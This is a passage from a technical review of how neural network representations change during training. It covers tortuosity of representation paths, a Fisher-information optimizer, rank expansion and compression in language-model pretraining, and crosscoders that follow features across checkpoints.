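It is harder to say what the extra length consists of. The order-4 networks already had the highest average tortuosity after 20 updates, although they needed about 175 to reach 75 percent accuracy. The path over those first 20 updates can hardly reflect the structure of a finished computation.

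Parities are also hard to learn by small steps. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain that a wrong guess about which inputs matter gives no feedback, because its parity is uncorrelated with the label even if all but one of the inputs are right. In their experiments, the time to a solution grew steeply with the order, and the error typically stayed flat for a long time before dropping suddenly. They also found that training steadily amplifies the right inputs during this plateau, although this progress doesn't show in the loss or the error. The long path of an order-4 network may therefore consist partly of progress that doesn't show in the accuracy and partly of movement under a weak learning signal, and tortuosity doesn't distinguish between them.

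Order and difficulty rise together in all the parity experiments. A hard task with only one relevant factor, such as learning a sign when many labels are wrong, would help separate their effects. So would training on shuffled labels, which would show how indirect a path becomes when there is no rule to learn.

### The same comparison with images

Krishnagopal repeated the parity test with a small residual network on dSprites, a set of generated images of simple shapes whose size, rotation and position are known. In the first task, the label depended only on whether the shape was in the left or right half of the image. The second task added whether it was in the top or bottom half, and the third added whether it was small or large. After 35 passes through the data, the average tortuosities were 3.01, 4.93 and 7.13, and tortuosity increased with each added property in all ten seeds.

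Nearly all of the increase in this experiment came from path length, which rose from 3.83 to 8.53, while displacement fell only from 1.27 to 1.19. However, the networks learned the three-factor task less well. Test accuracy was 98 percent for one factor and 89 percent for three, and the three-factor results varied widely among seeds.

The test with the most natural images uses CIFAR-10. Each input is three unrelated photographs side by side, of which one, two or all three are relevant to the label. The label is again set by parity, based on whether each relevant photograph shows an animal or a vehicle. To compare networks at similar accuracy, Krishnagopal measured each path up to the epoch whose validation accuracy was closest to 70 percent. The average tortuosity was 1.54 with one relevant photograph, 4.41 with two and 8.13 with three, and the order was the same in all five seeds.

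The individual seeds are less uniform. For three photographs, tortuosity ranged from 4.4 to 13.9. For one photograph, one seed's path length and displacement were both 1.277, as they would be for a path of a single step. As in the first parity test, matching runs by accuracy probably means comparing a very short run with much longer ones. These images have no comparison at equal duration.

Displacement also has an upper limit of 1.41, and in the image experiments it already averages between 1.1 and 1.3. Path length has no limit, so any further movement, including movement caused by random batches of training data, goes almost entirely into the numerator.

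### Checkpoints, axes and other distances

In the sign-pattern task, keeping only every twentieth checkpoint reduced the average tortuosity from 1.26 to 1.09 for one sign and from 2.05 to 1.71 for four. The order of the four averages was the same at every spacing. *Describing Directional Cell Migration with a Characteristic Directionality Time* explains that measures of how straight a migrating cell's route is also depend on the time between recordings. Tortuosities from different experiments are therefore comparable only if the checkpoints are similarly spaced.

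The choice of distance seems to matter less. Krishnagopal recomputed the sign-pattern paths with a plain entry-by-entry distance and with one derived from CKA. The averages stayed in order under both. The individual values stayed in order in eight of the ten seeds with the entry-by-entry distance and nine with the CKA distance, compared with all ten for the Bures distance. According to the appendix, all three distances are computed from the same covariance states, so none appears to ignore a rotation between two checkpoints. A path of Gram matrices would test whether the relations between inputs also take a less direct route.

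Another check applied the same change of axes to every checkpoint and adjusted the outgoing weights so that the network still computed the same function. Reordering or rotating the units left the tortuosity unchanged, as it must mathematically. Multiplying each unit by its own factor between 0.5 and 2 changed the tortuosity by 2.4 percent on average and by 7 percent at most.

With 32 units, the effects of such factors may largely cancel. In the two-mode example, suppose each mode has its own unit. Multiplying the weaker mode's unit by 1.73 and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number raises the tortuosity from 4.3 to 5.8. The reassuring result therefore may not hold for layers where a few units carry most of the variation.

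### Does an indirect path predict later drift?

Researchers already know which task a network was trained on, so tortuosity is worth measuring mainly if it also distinguishes networks trained on the same task. Krishnagopal tests this on the four sign-pattern tasks with 30 new seeds, for 120 runs in total. After 180 passes through the data, Krishnagopal measures the Bures distance that each layer moves over the next 30 passes. Separately, Krishnagopal adds a small random change to all the weights, 2 percent of their total size, and measures how far each layer moves on average over five such changes.

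With the differences between tasks removed, an increase of one standard deviation in tortuosity is associated with 0.87 standard deviations more movement in the 30 extra passes and 0.51 more under random changes to the weights. Krishnagopal tested these associations by shuffling the tortuosities among seeds, keeping the four values from each seed together. Associations this strong arose in the shuffled data with probabilities of 0.0015 and 0.001, respectively. The displacement between the start and end of training predicted neither outcome.

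The result for continued training could also arise because some runs had not finished learning by pass 180. A layer still moving at that point is likely to have moved more in the preceding passes, making its path longer, and to keep moving in the next 30. The regression controls for the task but not for the loss or the layer's speed at pass 180.

Neuroscientists usually reserve the word drift for a different situation, in which representations change while performance stays steady. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) excludes cases in which performance improves or deteriorates, and *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) counts only changes after the loss or behaviour has become steady. In machine learning, a common source of such drift is the random choice of training examples for each update. But Krishnagopal's earlier runs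 on these tasks used the whole training set at every update. If the stability runs did the same, random sampling could not have caused their later movement, which leaves further learning or oscillation of the optimizer. Measuring drift only after the loss had levelled off would help distinguish between these.

The result with random weight changes is the stronger of the two, because unfinished training is a less obvious explanation for it. Still, the path may hold no information that the final state lacks. The Bures distance is highly sensitive to barely used directions, so a layer with many of them could have both a long path and a large response to perturbation. Krishnagopal compares tortuosity with the displacement between the endpoints, which is probably not their most relevant property. Comparing tortuosity with the spectrum of the final state would be a stricter test.

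### An optimizer that makes movement costly

The Bures distance also offers a way to change the path. For a very small change dα in the weights, the squared distance that the state moves is approximately

$$d_B^2 \approx \tfrac{1}{4}\, d\alpha^\top G\, d\alpha .$$

The matrix G is the quantum Fisher information, here for changes in the weights. It shows which combinations of weights move the representation most. Krishnagopal's representation natural gradient, or RepNG, divides by it:

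$$\Delta\alpha = -\gamma\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L ,$$

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, γ the learning rate, and λ a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose that two weight directions lower the loss equally fast, but one moves the representation twice as far as the other. The entries of G are then in the ratio 4 to 1, and apart from the effect of λ, RepNG takes a step four times as long in the direction that moves it less.

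Krishnagopal proves that this gives the largest immediate fall in the loss for a fixed amount of movement, with λ adding a penalty for any change to the weights. The theorem applies to one small step, and a series of such steps need not make the whole path short, so the preprint includes experiments to test whether they do.

The test used a network with 6 inputs, hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, and 4 outputs. Every optimizer could adjust only the same 24 random combinations of the network's weights. Training stopped at 72 percent validation accuracy, and the table gives averages over 30 seeds.

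| Optimizer | Updates | Path length | Displacement | Tortuosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNG | 65.8 | 1.21 | 0.64 | 1.90 |
| Output natural gradient | 31.7 | 1.43 | 0.72 | 1.99 |
| Gradient descent | 62.3 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 2.08 |
| Adam | 47.3 | 1.95 | 0.74 | 2.66 |

RepNG took the most direct paths, although it needed the most updates. Its tortuosity was 29 percent lower than Adam's, and because its displacement was the smallest of the four, the whole reduction must come from its shorter path. The advantage over Adam narrowed to 19 percent with 36 weight combinations and 17 percent with 48, so it's unclear how much would remain if all the weights could change.

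Adam is an odd baseline for this setting because it adapts the step size separately for each coordinate, so its path depends on which coordinates describe the weights. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of transformers, the networks behind most language models. The two copies in each pair started with the same function, but the weights inside their attention layers were rotated relative to each other. Under ordinary gradient descent the copies remained indistinguishable. Under Adam they diverged at the first update, and by the end of training the matrices that determine attention differed by 56 percent.

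In Krishnagopal's test, each coordinate is a random mixture of weights, so Adam adapts its steps to mixtures that have no special role in the network. Its path there may be poor evidence of how it behaves on ordinary weights. The parity experiments also used Adam or a close variant. Someone would have to repeat them with gradient descent to find out whether the effect of order depends on the optimizer.

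The comparison with plain gradient descent is more informative, and RepNG's advantage there is much smaller, at 9 percent. The p-value of 0.026 would not be significant after a standard correction for comparing RepNG with three other methods.

The closest rival is the output natural gradient, which uses the same idea but measures how much a step changes the network's predictions instead of its hidden layer. At equal accuracy, the difference between the two methods could easily be chance (p = 0.32). Krishnagopal then ran both for 120 updates with the same maximum step size, over 20 seeds, and found a clear difference, with 2.51 for RepNG and 3.52 for the output method. But the output method had needed only half as many updates to reach the accuracy threshold, so after 120 it had probably gone much further past the threshold than RepNG, and the extra training would have lengthened its path.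 These two experiments don't show whether controlling the hidden layer has any advantage over controlling the output.

### Sensitivity to known factors

Tortuosity contains no information about what the layer represents. For that, Krishnagopal applies the quantum Fisher information to changes in the input. If φ lists small changes to known factors, such as the size or position of a shape, then

$$d_B^2 \approx \tfrac{1}{4}\, d\varphi^\top F\, d\varphi ,$$

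and each diagonal entry of F measures how strongly one factor moves the state. When the directions of variation stay fixed and only their shares p change, the entry for factor a is

$$F_{aa} = \sum_i \frac{1}{p_i}\left(\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial \varphi_a}\right)^2 .$$

In a hypothetical layer with two units, unit 1 carries factor A with variance 3, unit 2 carries factor B with variance 1, and neither responds to factor C. Stretching A by 1 percent raises unit 1's share from 0.750 to 0.754, and the formula gives a sensitivity of 0.75. The sensitivity for C is 0. The sensitivity for B is also 0.75, although B accounts for a third as much variation as A, because any share unit 2 gains comes from unit 1. Sensitivity therefore does not measure how much of a layer's variation a factor accounts for.

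In the first test, the inputs had eight numerical factors, and the label depended only on the signs of two. Before training, these two accounted for 22 percent of the total sensitivity in the last hidden layer, close to the 25 percent expected if all eight mattered equally. After training, they accounted for 93 percent in that layer, on average over ten seeds, and 63 percent in the layer before it. A simpler measure, the squared change in the activations, gave 84 percent in the last layer, so most of the effect is visible without Bures geometry.

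The other test used the same images and changed only the task. Krishnagopal trained identical networks on dSprites hearts to report size, horizontal position or vertical position. The factor a network was trained to report accounted for 100 percent of the sensitivity for size, 72 percent for horizontal position and 73 percent for vertical position. In every run, it accounted for more than any other factor. This is good evidence that the sensitivity depends on the task, not just the images.

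It is weaker evidence about the content of the features. In the numerical test, Krishnagopal probes a factor by multiplying it by a number slightly above or below 1, which never changes its sign. A layer that stored only the two relevant signs would solve the task perfectly but have zero sensitivity to both factors. The 93 percent therefore comes from the sizes of the two factors, which don't affect the label. Presumably the layer still carries those sizes because its units respond gradually instead of switching between two values.

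Centring can also hide a layer's sensitivity to a feature. Suppose that a layer represents horizontal position by a steady increase in activation from left to right. Moving every heart one step to the right would add the same amount to every response, and subtracting the average would remove that change. The measured sensitivity to position would be zero, even though the position could be read from the layer.

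The experimenter also chooses which factors to test, so a property missing from the list cannot appear in the result. The eight percentages add up to 100 whatever the network has learned. They also cannot distinguish between different uses of the same factors. A layer that represents two signs separately and one that represents only their parity could both be sensitive almost entirely to the same two inputs.

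## Expansion and compression of representations during training

Krishnagopal's networks had a few dozen hidden units. For language models with billions of weights, researchers usually measure something simpler than path length, the number of directions in which a layer's activations vary at each checkpoint. This number can rise and fall during training even while the loss falls steadily. Several papers link these changes to what the network can do at the time. The evidence that the changes occur is fairly good, but the evidence for what they mean is much weaker.

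### Three measures of a spectrum

The singular values of an activation matrix measure how far the activations extend along each of their main directions. If the matrix is centred, the square of each singular value is proportional to the variance along that direction. The rank of a matrix is the number of nonzero singular values. It isn't very informative for real activations, because nearly all of their singular values are at least slightly above zero. The measures below take the sizes of the singular values into account.

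In terms of singular values, the stable rank from the previous section is

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2} .$$

Effective rank turns the spectrum into shares $p_i$ that add up to 1 and takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big) .$$

If k directions have equal shares and the rest have none, the result is k. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, compute the shares from the variances, which are the squared singular values, and call the result RankMe. Gowda and Mittal compute them from the singular values themselves. The two versions can differ a lot:

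| Singular values | Stable rank | Effective rank, squared values (RankMe) | Effective rank, plain values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, 1, 1, 1 | 1.19 | 1.84 | 3.17 |

The four directions in the second row have an effective rank of about one, two or three, depending on the formula. Effective ranks from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

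The spectral decay exponent, alpha-ReQ, describes how quickly the variances fall when sorted from largest to smallest. Li and colleagues find that in language models these variances roughly follow a power law, with the i-th variance proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. The second and third directions have 1/2 and 1/3 of the first direction's variance when α = 1, and 1/4 and 1/9 when α = 2. A larger exponent therefore concentrates the variance in fewer directions and lowers RankMe. For four directions, exponents of 0, 1 and 2 give a RankMe of 4, 3.46 and 2.43. RankMe can't exceed the number of units in the layer, whereas the exponent doesn't depend on that number.

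### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues measured RankMe and alpha-ReQ at the public checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia language models. The OLMo-2 models had 1 and 7 billion weights and were trained on about 4 trillion tokens. The Pythia models had 160 million to 12 billion weights. The researchers ran 15,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web text, through each checkpoint and kept the last layer's activations at the last token of each sequence. The model calculates its next-token probabilities directly from this vector, which can contain information from all the preceding text.

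The loss fell almost steadily throughout pretraining, but the rank did not. During the first phase, which the group calls "warmup", the representations quickly collapse onto a few dominant directions. This happens while the learning rate is still rising to its full value. In the "entropy-seeking" phase that follows, RankMe grows two- to threefold. In the "compression-seeking" phase, it falls again as the variance concentrates in the leading directions. (The names describe changes in the spectrum, and the training objective does not reward either of them.)

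The pattern held for different numbers of sequences, sequence lengths and text collections, and in the intermediate layers as well as the last one. It also appeared in the Pythia models with fewer than a billion weights. But at the end of the longest runs, the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model may go through further expansion and compression.

The first two phases need not involve anything specific to language. In the two-layer linear network with modes of strength 3 and 1, the hidden layer's RankMe falls from 2 to 1.05 and then rises to 1.75. But it doesn't fall again, so this network has no counterpart to the third phase.

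### Short phrases first, facts later

Li and colleagues link the expansion to memorising short phrases and the compression to using longer stretches of context. They measured memorisation by comparing each Pythia model with a simple predictor that only looks up text. The predictor finds the longest ending of the text so far that occurs anywhere in the training data and counts what followed it there. On answers from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, that ending was five tokens or shorter in 89 percent of cases. The memorisation score is the rank correlation between the probabilities that the model and the predictor assign to the answers.

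In five Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion weights, the memorisation score rose during the expansion, peaked near the end of that phase, and then stayed level or fell slightly during the compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed low for a long time, then rose suddenly at about the point where the memorisation score levelled off, so most of the improvement came during the compression. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases.

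The timing is informative, but the tests don't fully support the interpretation. TriviaQA accuracy depends on recalling facts as well as reading the question, and the experiment doesn't vary how far back in the text the relevant words are. A model could improve on TriviaQA by storing more facts, without using more context. Asking for the same fact with the relevant words at different distances would separate these two explanations.

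The group also correlated SciQ accuracy with the spectral measures across the checkpoints of each model. The correlations were between −0.62 and −0.89 for RankMe and between 0.54 and 0.84 for alpha-ReQ, so accuracy tended to be higher when representations were more concentrated. But successive checkpoints of one run are not independent observations, and almost any quantity that changes steadily late in training will correlate with an accuracy that is still rising. SciQ accuracy also improved while RankMe was growing, so the sign of the correlation depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

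### A toy model that compresses with nothing to generalise

To find what causes the phases, the group analysed a model simple enough to study mathematically. A linear layer produces the features, and a second layer turns them into a score for each class. The classes stand in for tokens, and training minimises cross-entropy, as in a language model.

As in the two-layer linear network, balanced layers stay balanced and each direction grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so more of what the network learns next goes into directions that are already large. Their initial growth rate depends on the number of examples in the most common class.

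All three phases appear if some classes are much more common than others and the layer has too few dimensions for the number of classes. The common classes separate first. The features then spread out as the predictions for these classes become more confident, which raises the rank. When the rare classes finally separate, no unused dimensions are left, so the network places them along directions it already uses. Most of the growth is along the largest direction, and the rank falls.

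Language models meet both conditions. A few words are very common and most are rare. The vocabulary also has tens of thousands of tokens, while the last layer has at most a few thousand units.

Li and colleagues removed each condition in turn. With equally common classes, the rank kept growing. The same happened with three dimensions for four classes. Three dimensions are enough because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. When squared error replaced cross-entropy, the expansion soon levelled off. These controls are good evidence that the conditions are necessary in the toy model, but they don't establish that the same mechanism operates in a transformer, whose features are not a linear function of its input.

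The toy model also weakens the case for linking compression to generalisation. Its inputs are all at right angles to one another, so changing the features of one input has no effect on the features of another. The inputs share no properties from which the model could generalise to new ones, yet its representations still compress. A fall in rank during pretraining may therefore only mean that the model has started learning the rare tokens.

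### What fine-tuning does to the rank

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further to follow instructions. Li and colleagues studied one such training sequence, the Tülu 3.1 recipe applied to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights.

| Stage | Training signal | RankMe |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers to copy | Rises |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Pairs of answers, one preferred to the other | Rises |
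| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Automatic checks, such as whether a solution is correct | Falls |

The DPO loss has the same form as a contrastive loss, which pushes the representations of a good and a bad example apart. Earlier work on vision models found that contrastive training raises the rank of representations.

They suggest that the expansion during supervised fine-tuning reflects memorised examples and makes a model less robust to other data. To test this, they fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of the 1-billion-weight OLMo-2 model on a set of dialogues. Later checkpoints reached a lower loss on similar dialogues, but their loss on a different set stopped improving or got slightly worse. They also fine-tuned each checkpoint on data closer to the test questions and compared the two versions. The version trained on the dialogues won 14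 percent of comparisons for an early checkpoint and 9 percent for a late one, so the choice of fine-tuning data mattered more after longer pretraining.

This experiment varied the length of pretraining and did not directly control the amount of expansion during fine-tuning. The later checkpoints had higher RankMe, but they also had the other improvements that come with more pretraining. Testing the proposed link would require limiting the expansion during fine-tuning and checking whether the model became more robust.

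For reinforcement learning, the group used problems from a mathematics competition and counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct. After 2,400 training steps, the model solved more problems than its predecessor with 16 attempts per problem but fewer with 256. This fits the view that reinforcement learning narrows the range of solutions a model relies on, which would parallel the fall in RankMe. However, this is a single model and the three stages always come in the same order, so each stage's effect might depend on the earlier ones.

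### Independent measurements from 2026

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) found the expansion and compression in transformers that they trained themselves, with 254 million weights, on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. RankMe rose early and fell later, while the decay exponent fell and then rose, although the timing and size of the changes differed between layers. The team does not report an initial collapse, but its checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart, so it could easily have missed a short one.

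Cheng and colleagues trained some of their models to produce step-by-step logical derivations before training them on ordinary text. Late in training, these models had the lowest RankMe, and by the end they averaged 87 percent accuracy on 17 simple language tasks, compared with 77 percent for a model trained only on text. They also lost less accuracy when the researchers set 40 percent of the weights to zero. These results fit the idea that compression is beneficial, but logic training may have improved the models in other ways and lowered the rank as a side effect. Each result also comes from a single full-length run.

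Whether the collapse occurs seems to depend on the model's starting weights. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) computes effective rank at every checkpoint while models learn to forecast time series. In a model with random starting weights, the representation collapsed and then expanded, as in the first two phases that Li and colleagues describe. A model pretrained on language started with a compressed representation and apparently skipped the collapse. Its effective rank fell only moderately on the time series but sharply on ordinary text, as the model lost directions it had used for language.

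In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) give the strongest reason not to treat rank as a measure of ability. They trained 108 small OLMo-style models, with 4 to 75 million non-embedding weights, and varied the batch size, weight decay, learning rate and amount of training text. They mainly studied the unembedding matrix, which turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token.

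The best models tended to have a high effective rank, contrary to what the compression phase would suggest, but there were many exceptions. Among models of one size with nearly the same loss, the rank varied from about 40 to 80 percent of its maximum. Larger batches and stronger weight decay both raised the rank, but neither reliably lowered the loss.

The smallest Pythia models get worse late in training, which researchers had attributed to a low rank. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-weight model that matched the corresponding Pythia model except in how it arranges its attention layers. Its rank didn't collapse and its loss didn't rise. When they trained it with a much smaller batch and less text, the rank fell substantially but the loss still didn't rise, so a low rank is not enough to cause the deterioration.

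None of this directly contradicts the phases. Kulkarni and colleagues compare finished models trained under different settings, while Li and colleagues compare checkpoints from a single run, and they focus on different matrices. Kulkarni's group also measured the last layer's activations, whose rank varied much less than that of the unembedding matrix and didn't explain the differences in performance either. If batch size alone can change a rank this much, the learning-rate schedule might also account for part of the change within a run. Li's warmup phase coincides with the rise in the learning rate, and training the same model with a shorter or longer rise would show whether the timing of the collapse changes with it.

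### Collapse and recovery in 4,084 small networks

Gowda and Mittal ask whether the course of the rank is related to whether training succeeds at all. Their small networks, which had to reproduce a random linear map, had up to 64 hidden layers and only 32 training inputs. At each recorded epoch the pair took the stable rank of whichever layer had the lowest, and they sorted the runs by how this number changed:

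| Category | Stable rank of the lowest layer | Runs | Final loss below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High throughout | Above 1.5 at every recorded epoch | 1,746 | 35% |
| Collapse and recovery | 1.5 or less at some epoch, then above 1.5 at the end and more than 0.1 above its minimum | 187 | 83% |
| Low to the end | 1.5 or less at some epoch, with no such recovery | 1,045 | 41% |
| Destructive collapse | 1.05 or less both at its minimum and at the end | 1,106 | 1% |

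The destructive category also requires a final effective rank of 1.5 or less, and the "low to the end" category one above 1.5.

Outside the recovery group, 27 percent of runs succeeded, or 37 percent if the destructive runs are also excluded.

The categories depend on the last epoch, which favours the recovered runs. Suppose two networks both have a stable rank of 1.2 after 50 epochs. One learns the task, which requires it to use more directions, and its rank rises to 2.8. The other gets stuck at 1.2. The first counts as a recovery and the second as low to the end only once training is over, so the categories partly depend on which network learned.

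"Collapse" can also be a misleading word, because the networks in the destructive runs started with hardly any directions to lose. Half of the configurations in the main experiment started from weight matrices of rank one. In a repetition with three random seeds, all 2,846 destructive runs already had a stable rank of 1.05 or less after a single update. The statistical adjustment doesn't account for the choice of starting weights, so part of the remaining association may come from that choice.

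Gowda and Mittal avoided the problem with the last epoch by sorting 2,268 networks again, using only the ranks recorded in the first quarter of training to forecast which would succeed. Of the 618 that had already collapsed and begun to recover, 36 percent eventually succeeded, compared with 5 percent of the 930 that were still stuck. The contrast was similar at 10 and 50 percent of training, and it held across 20 combinations of thresholds for defining collapse and recovery.

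This is better evidence that the path contains early information about whether training will succeed, but the comparison doesn't adjust for the network's settings, such as the optimizer. The odds of success were hundreds of times as high with Adam as with plain gradient descent. If networks trained with Adam also recover earlier, the rank could predict success mostly because it reflects which optimizer was used.

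Another of their analyses suggests that the path may add little to predictions of a run's success. The score is how often a successful run receives a higher predicted chance of success than a failed one, so guessing scores 0.5. Predictions from the settings alone scored 0.946, and adding the category of the whole trajectory raised this to 0.966. Even that small gain comes from categories that depend on the final epoch.

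In more realistic networks, the same kind of trajectory was associated with different outcomes. Gowda and Mittal trained 306 image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Among the fully connected networks, those that recovered again had a lower loss than those that stayed at a low rank. They also grouped 48 vision transformers by trajectory after a quarter of training. Of the networks that had never collapsed, 90 percent succeeded, compared with 11 of the 15 that had recovered. Only two had stayed at a low rank, and both failed.

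Plain convolutional networks showed the opposite pattern. All 18 whose rank stayed high failed to learn. They had 32 layers and a sine nonlinearity, and their gradients had shrunk to zero, so they kept the high rank of an untrained network. Another plain convolutional network had a stable rank of 1.05 but classified 90 percent of the test images correctly. Its effective rank stayed above 10, which is why the definition of destructive collapse requires both measures to be low. All 41 convolutional networks that met the definition did no better than guessing, but the thresholds were chosen using these same runs.

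A successful network may have a stable rank near 1 simply because Gowda and Mittal's formula uses the activations without subtracting each unit's average. Take two units whose responses to four images are (11, 10), (9, 10), (10, 11) and (10, 9). The images differ equally along two directions, so the stable rank after centring is 2. Before centring it is only 1.002, because the large average response shared by all the images dominates the spectrum. In a layer whose units produce mostly positive numbers, a very low stable rank may therefore indicate little about how well the layer distinguishes its inputs.

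### How many directions, but not which

A change in rank shows that the representation has changed, but the representation can also change while its rank stays constant, because all these measures depend only on the singular values. Suppose a layer separates animals from vehicles at one checkpoint, and by the next it instead separates indoor from outdoor scenes equally strongly. The layer has lost one feature and gained another, but the singular values and every rank computed from them would stay the same.

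A rising rank does not necessarily mean new features either. If the largest of the singular values (4, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to 2, RankMe rises from 1.84 to 3.17, although the layer still varies in the same four directions. The two- to threefold expansion in language models could come from new distinctions, a more even balance among existing ones, or both. Telling these apart would require comparing the directions themselves or following individual features across checkpoints.

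The rank also needn't match the number of independent directions a network has to learn. Gowda and Mittal varied this number from 1 to 64 in their random maps, but the average stable rank of the narrowest layer stayed between 2.7 and 2.8 and was uncorrelated with the number of directions. Jacot's theory predicts a close match, but for very deep networks trained with weight decay, which these were not. The averages also include many networks that never learned the task, so they are weak evidence of how successful networks behave.

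The strongest evidence from language models comes from an experiment by Li and colleagues. They deleted directions from the representations of fully trained models and tested the models on SciQ, where guessing among the four options gives about 25 percent accuracy.

| Model | Intact | Without the top 10 directions | Only the top 10 | Only the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 84% | 85% | 23% | 32% |
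| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 90% | 89% | 20% | 33% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 97% | 97% | 16% | 31% |

Removing the 10 directions with the most variance hardly changed accuracy, and models left with only those directions did no better than guessing. Li and colleagues conclude that performance depends on the whole spectrum, which justifies a measure that includes all of it. But RankMe weights each direction by its variance, so it is most sensitive to changes in the directions that this task can do without. The result also fits poorly with the idea that compression gathers useful information into the dominant directions.

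Comparisons between layers support the same conclusion. Within a transformer, effective rank often falls towards the middle layers and rises again towards the output. Skean and colleagues argued that the compressed layers hold the best representations. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that representations in these layers depend strongly on which words a text contains and capture its meaning relatively poorly. Texts with different meanings separate cleanly only in later layers, where the rank is already rising. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) changed the answer options in multiple-choice questions for two language models. The layer with the lowest effective rank stayed the same, and duplicating a wrong option changed accuracy more than it changed the geometry.

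## Following individual features through the pretraining of language models

A change in rank could mean that a language model has gained new features or that it uses the same ones more evenly. A distance between whole layers can't distinguish these cases, because it combines the changes over all inputs and units into one number that many different changes can produce. Single units don't help much either, since a unit often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents many more features than it has units. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and the directions can overlap because only a few features are active on any one token.

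Researchers look for these directions by training a second network on the language model's activations. Recent papers extend the method to many checkpoints at once, so that each feature's path can be traced through training.

### A dictionary of directions

A sparse autoencoder learns to copy a layer's activation vector x by way of a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, describe a common version with two steps:

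$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entry $f_i$ is the activation of feature i on the current token, and the vector $d_i$ is the feature's direction. The copy $\hat x$ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant. Training minimises

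$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \lVert d_i \rVert .$$

The first term penalises errors in the copy. The second, called an L1 penalty, grows with the total size of the features' contributions, so a larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. The penalty includes the length of each direction because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

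The penalty also selects one set of axes, which a Gram matrix can't do. In the first section's example, the cat and the dog lie on one axis at 5 and 10, and the truck lies on another at 15, so the contributions add up to 30. Axes turned by 53 degrees describe the same points exactly, but the contributions add up to 42, so the penalty favors the original animal and truck axes. This only helps if the features a network really uses are rarely active, which is an assumption.

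If a separate autoencoder were trained on each checkpoint, the feature numbering would be arbitrary, so feature 312 in one dictionary need not correspond to feature 312 in the next. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out* that matching features by similarity is error-prone, because dictionaries trained from different random seeds learn partly different features.

### One set of activations, one direction per checkpoint

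A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for several checkpoints. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to compare layers and models. Applied to checkpoints, it works as follows:

1. Run the same text through every checkpoint and record one layer's activation vector $x_c$ for each token and each checkpoint c.
2. Multiply each vector by that checkpoint's own encoder matrix, add up the results and apply ReLU. This gives one set of feature activations f for all the checkpoints.
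3. Reconstruct each checkpoint's vector from this shared set, using a separate direction $d_i^{\,c}$ for every feature at every checkpoint.

In symbols,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^{c}\, x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat x_c = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\,c} + b_{\text{dec}}^{c} ,$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c \lVert x_c - \hat x_c \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i f_i\, \lVert d_i^{\,c} \rVert .$$

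If a feature is absent at a checkpoint, a direction for it there would only add error and increase the loss, so training shrinks that direction to almost zero length. The direction's length therefore measures how strongly the feature is present, and its angle shows where the feature lies in activation space.

Suppose that a feature in a layer with two units responds to plural nouns:

| Checkpoint | Direction | Length | Angle | Change |
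|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | – | Absent |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0° | Appears |
| 3 | (3, 4) | 5 | 53° | Grows and rotates |
| 4 | (0, 5) | 5 | 90° | Rotates |
| 5 | (0, 1) | 1 | 90° | Fades |

If the feature's activation on the word "cats" is 2, it adds (6, 8) to the reconstruction at checkpoint 3 and (0, 2) at checkpoint 5. The feature's path across the five checkpoints is 13.3 units long but ends 1 unit from where it began. These units are arbitrary, since doubling all five directions and halving the activations would give the same reconstruction. Researchers usually divide the directions' lengths by the largest one, which here gives 0, 0.4, 1, 1 and 0.2.

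The angle also needs care. Every direction turns when the whole layer rotates, and only a turn relative to other features changes the geometry.

The shared activations come from all the checkpoints, including later ones. A long direction at an early checkpoint shows that the activations at that checkpoint differ on the tokens where the feature is active, but not that the model already uses that difference.

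### Features that decide between "is" and "are"

Bayazit and colleagues applied crosscoders to the middle layers of three language models with about 1 billion weights each: Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, which is multilingual. They looked for checkpoints where accuracy on grammar tests or the similarity of the activations changed sharply. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50 percent, which is guessing, to over 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, and then levelled off. The main crosscoders covered three checkpoints each:

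| Model | Training tokens at the three checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Pythia | 1, 4 and 286 billion |
| OLMo | 4, 33 and 3,048 billion |
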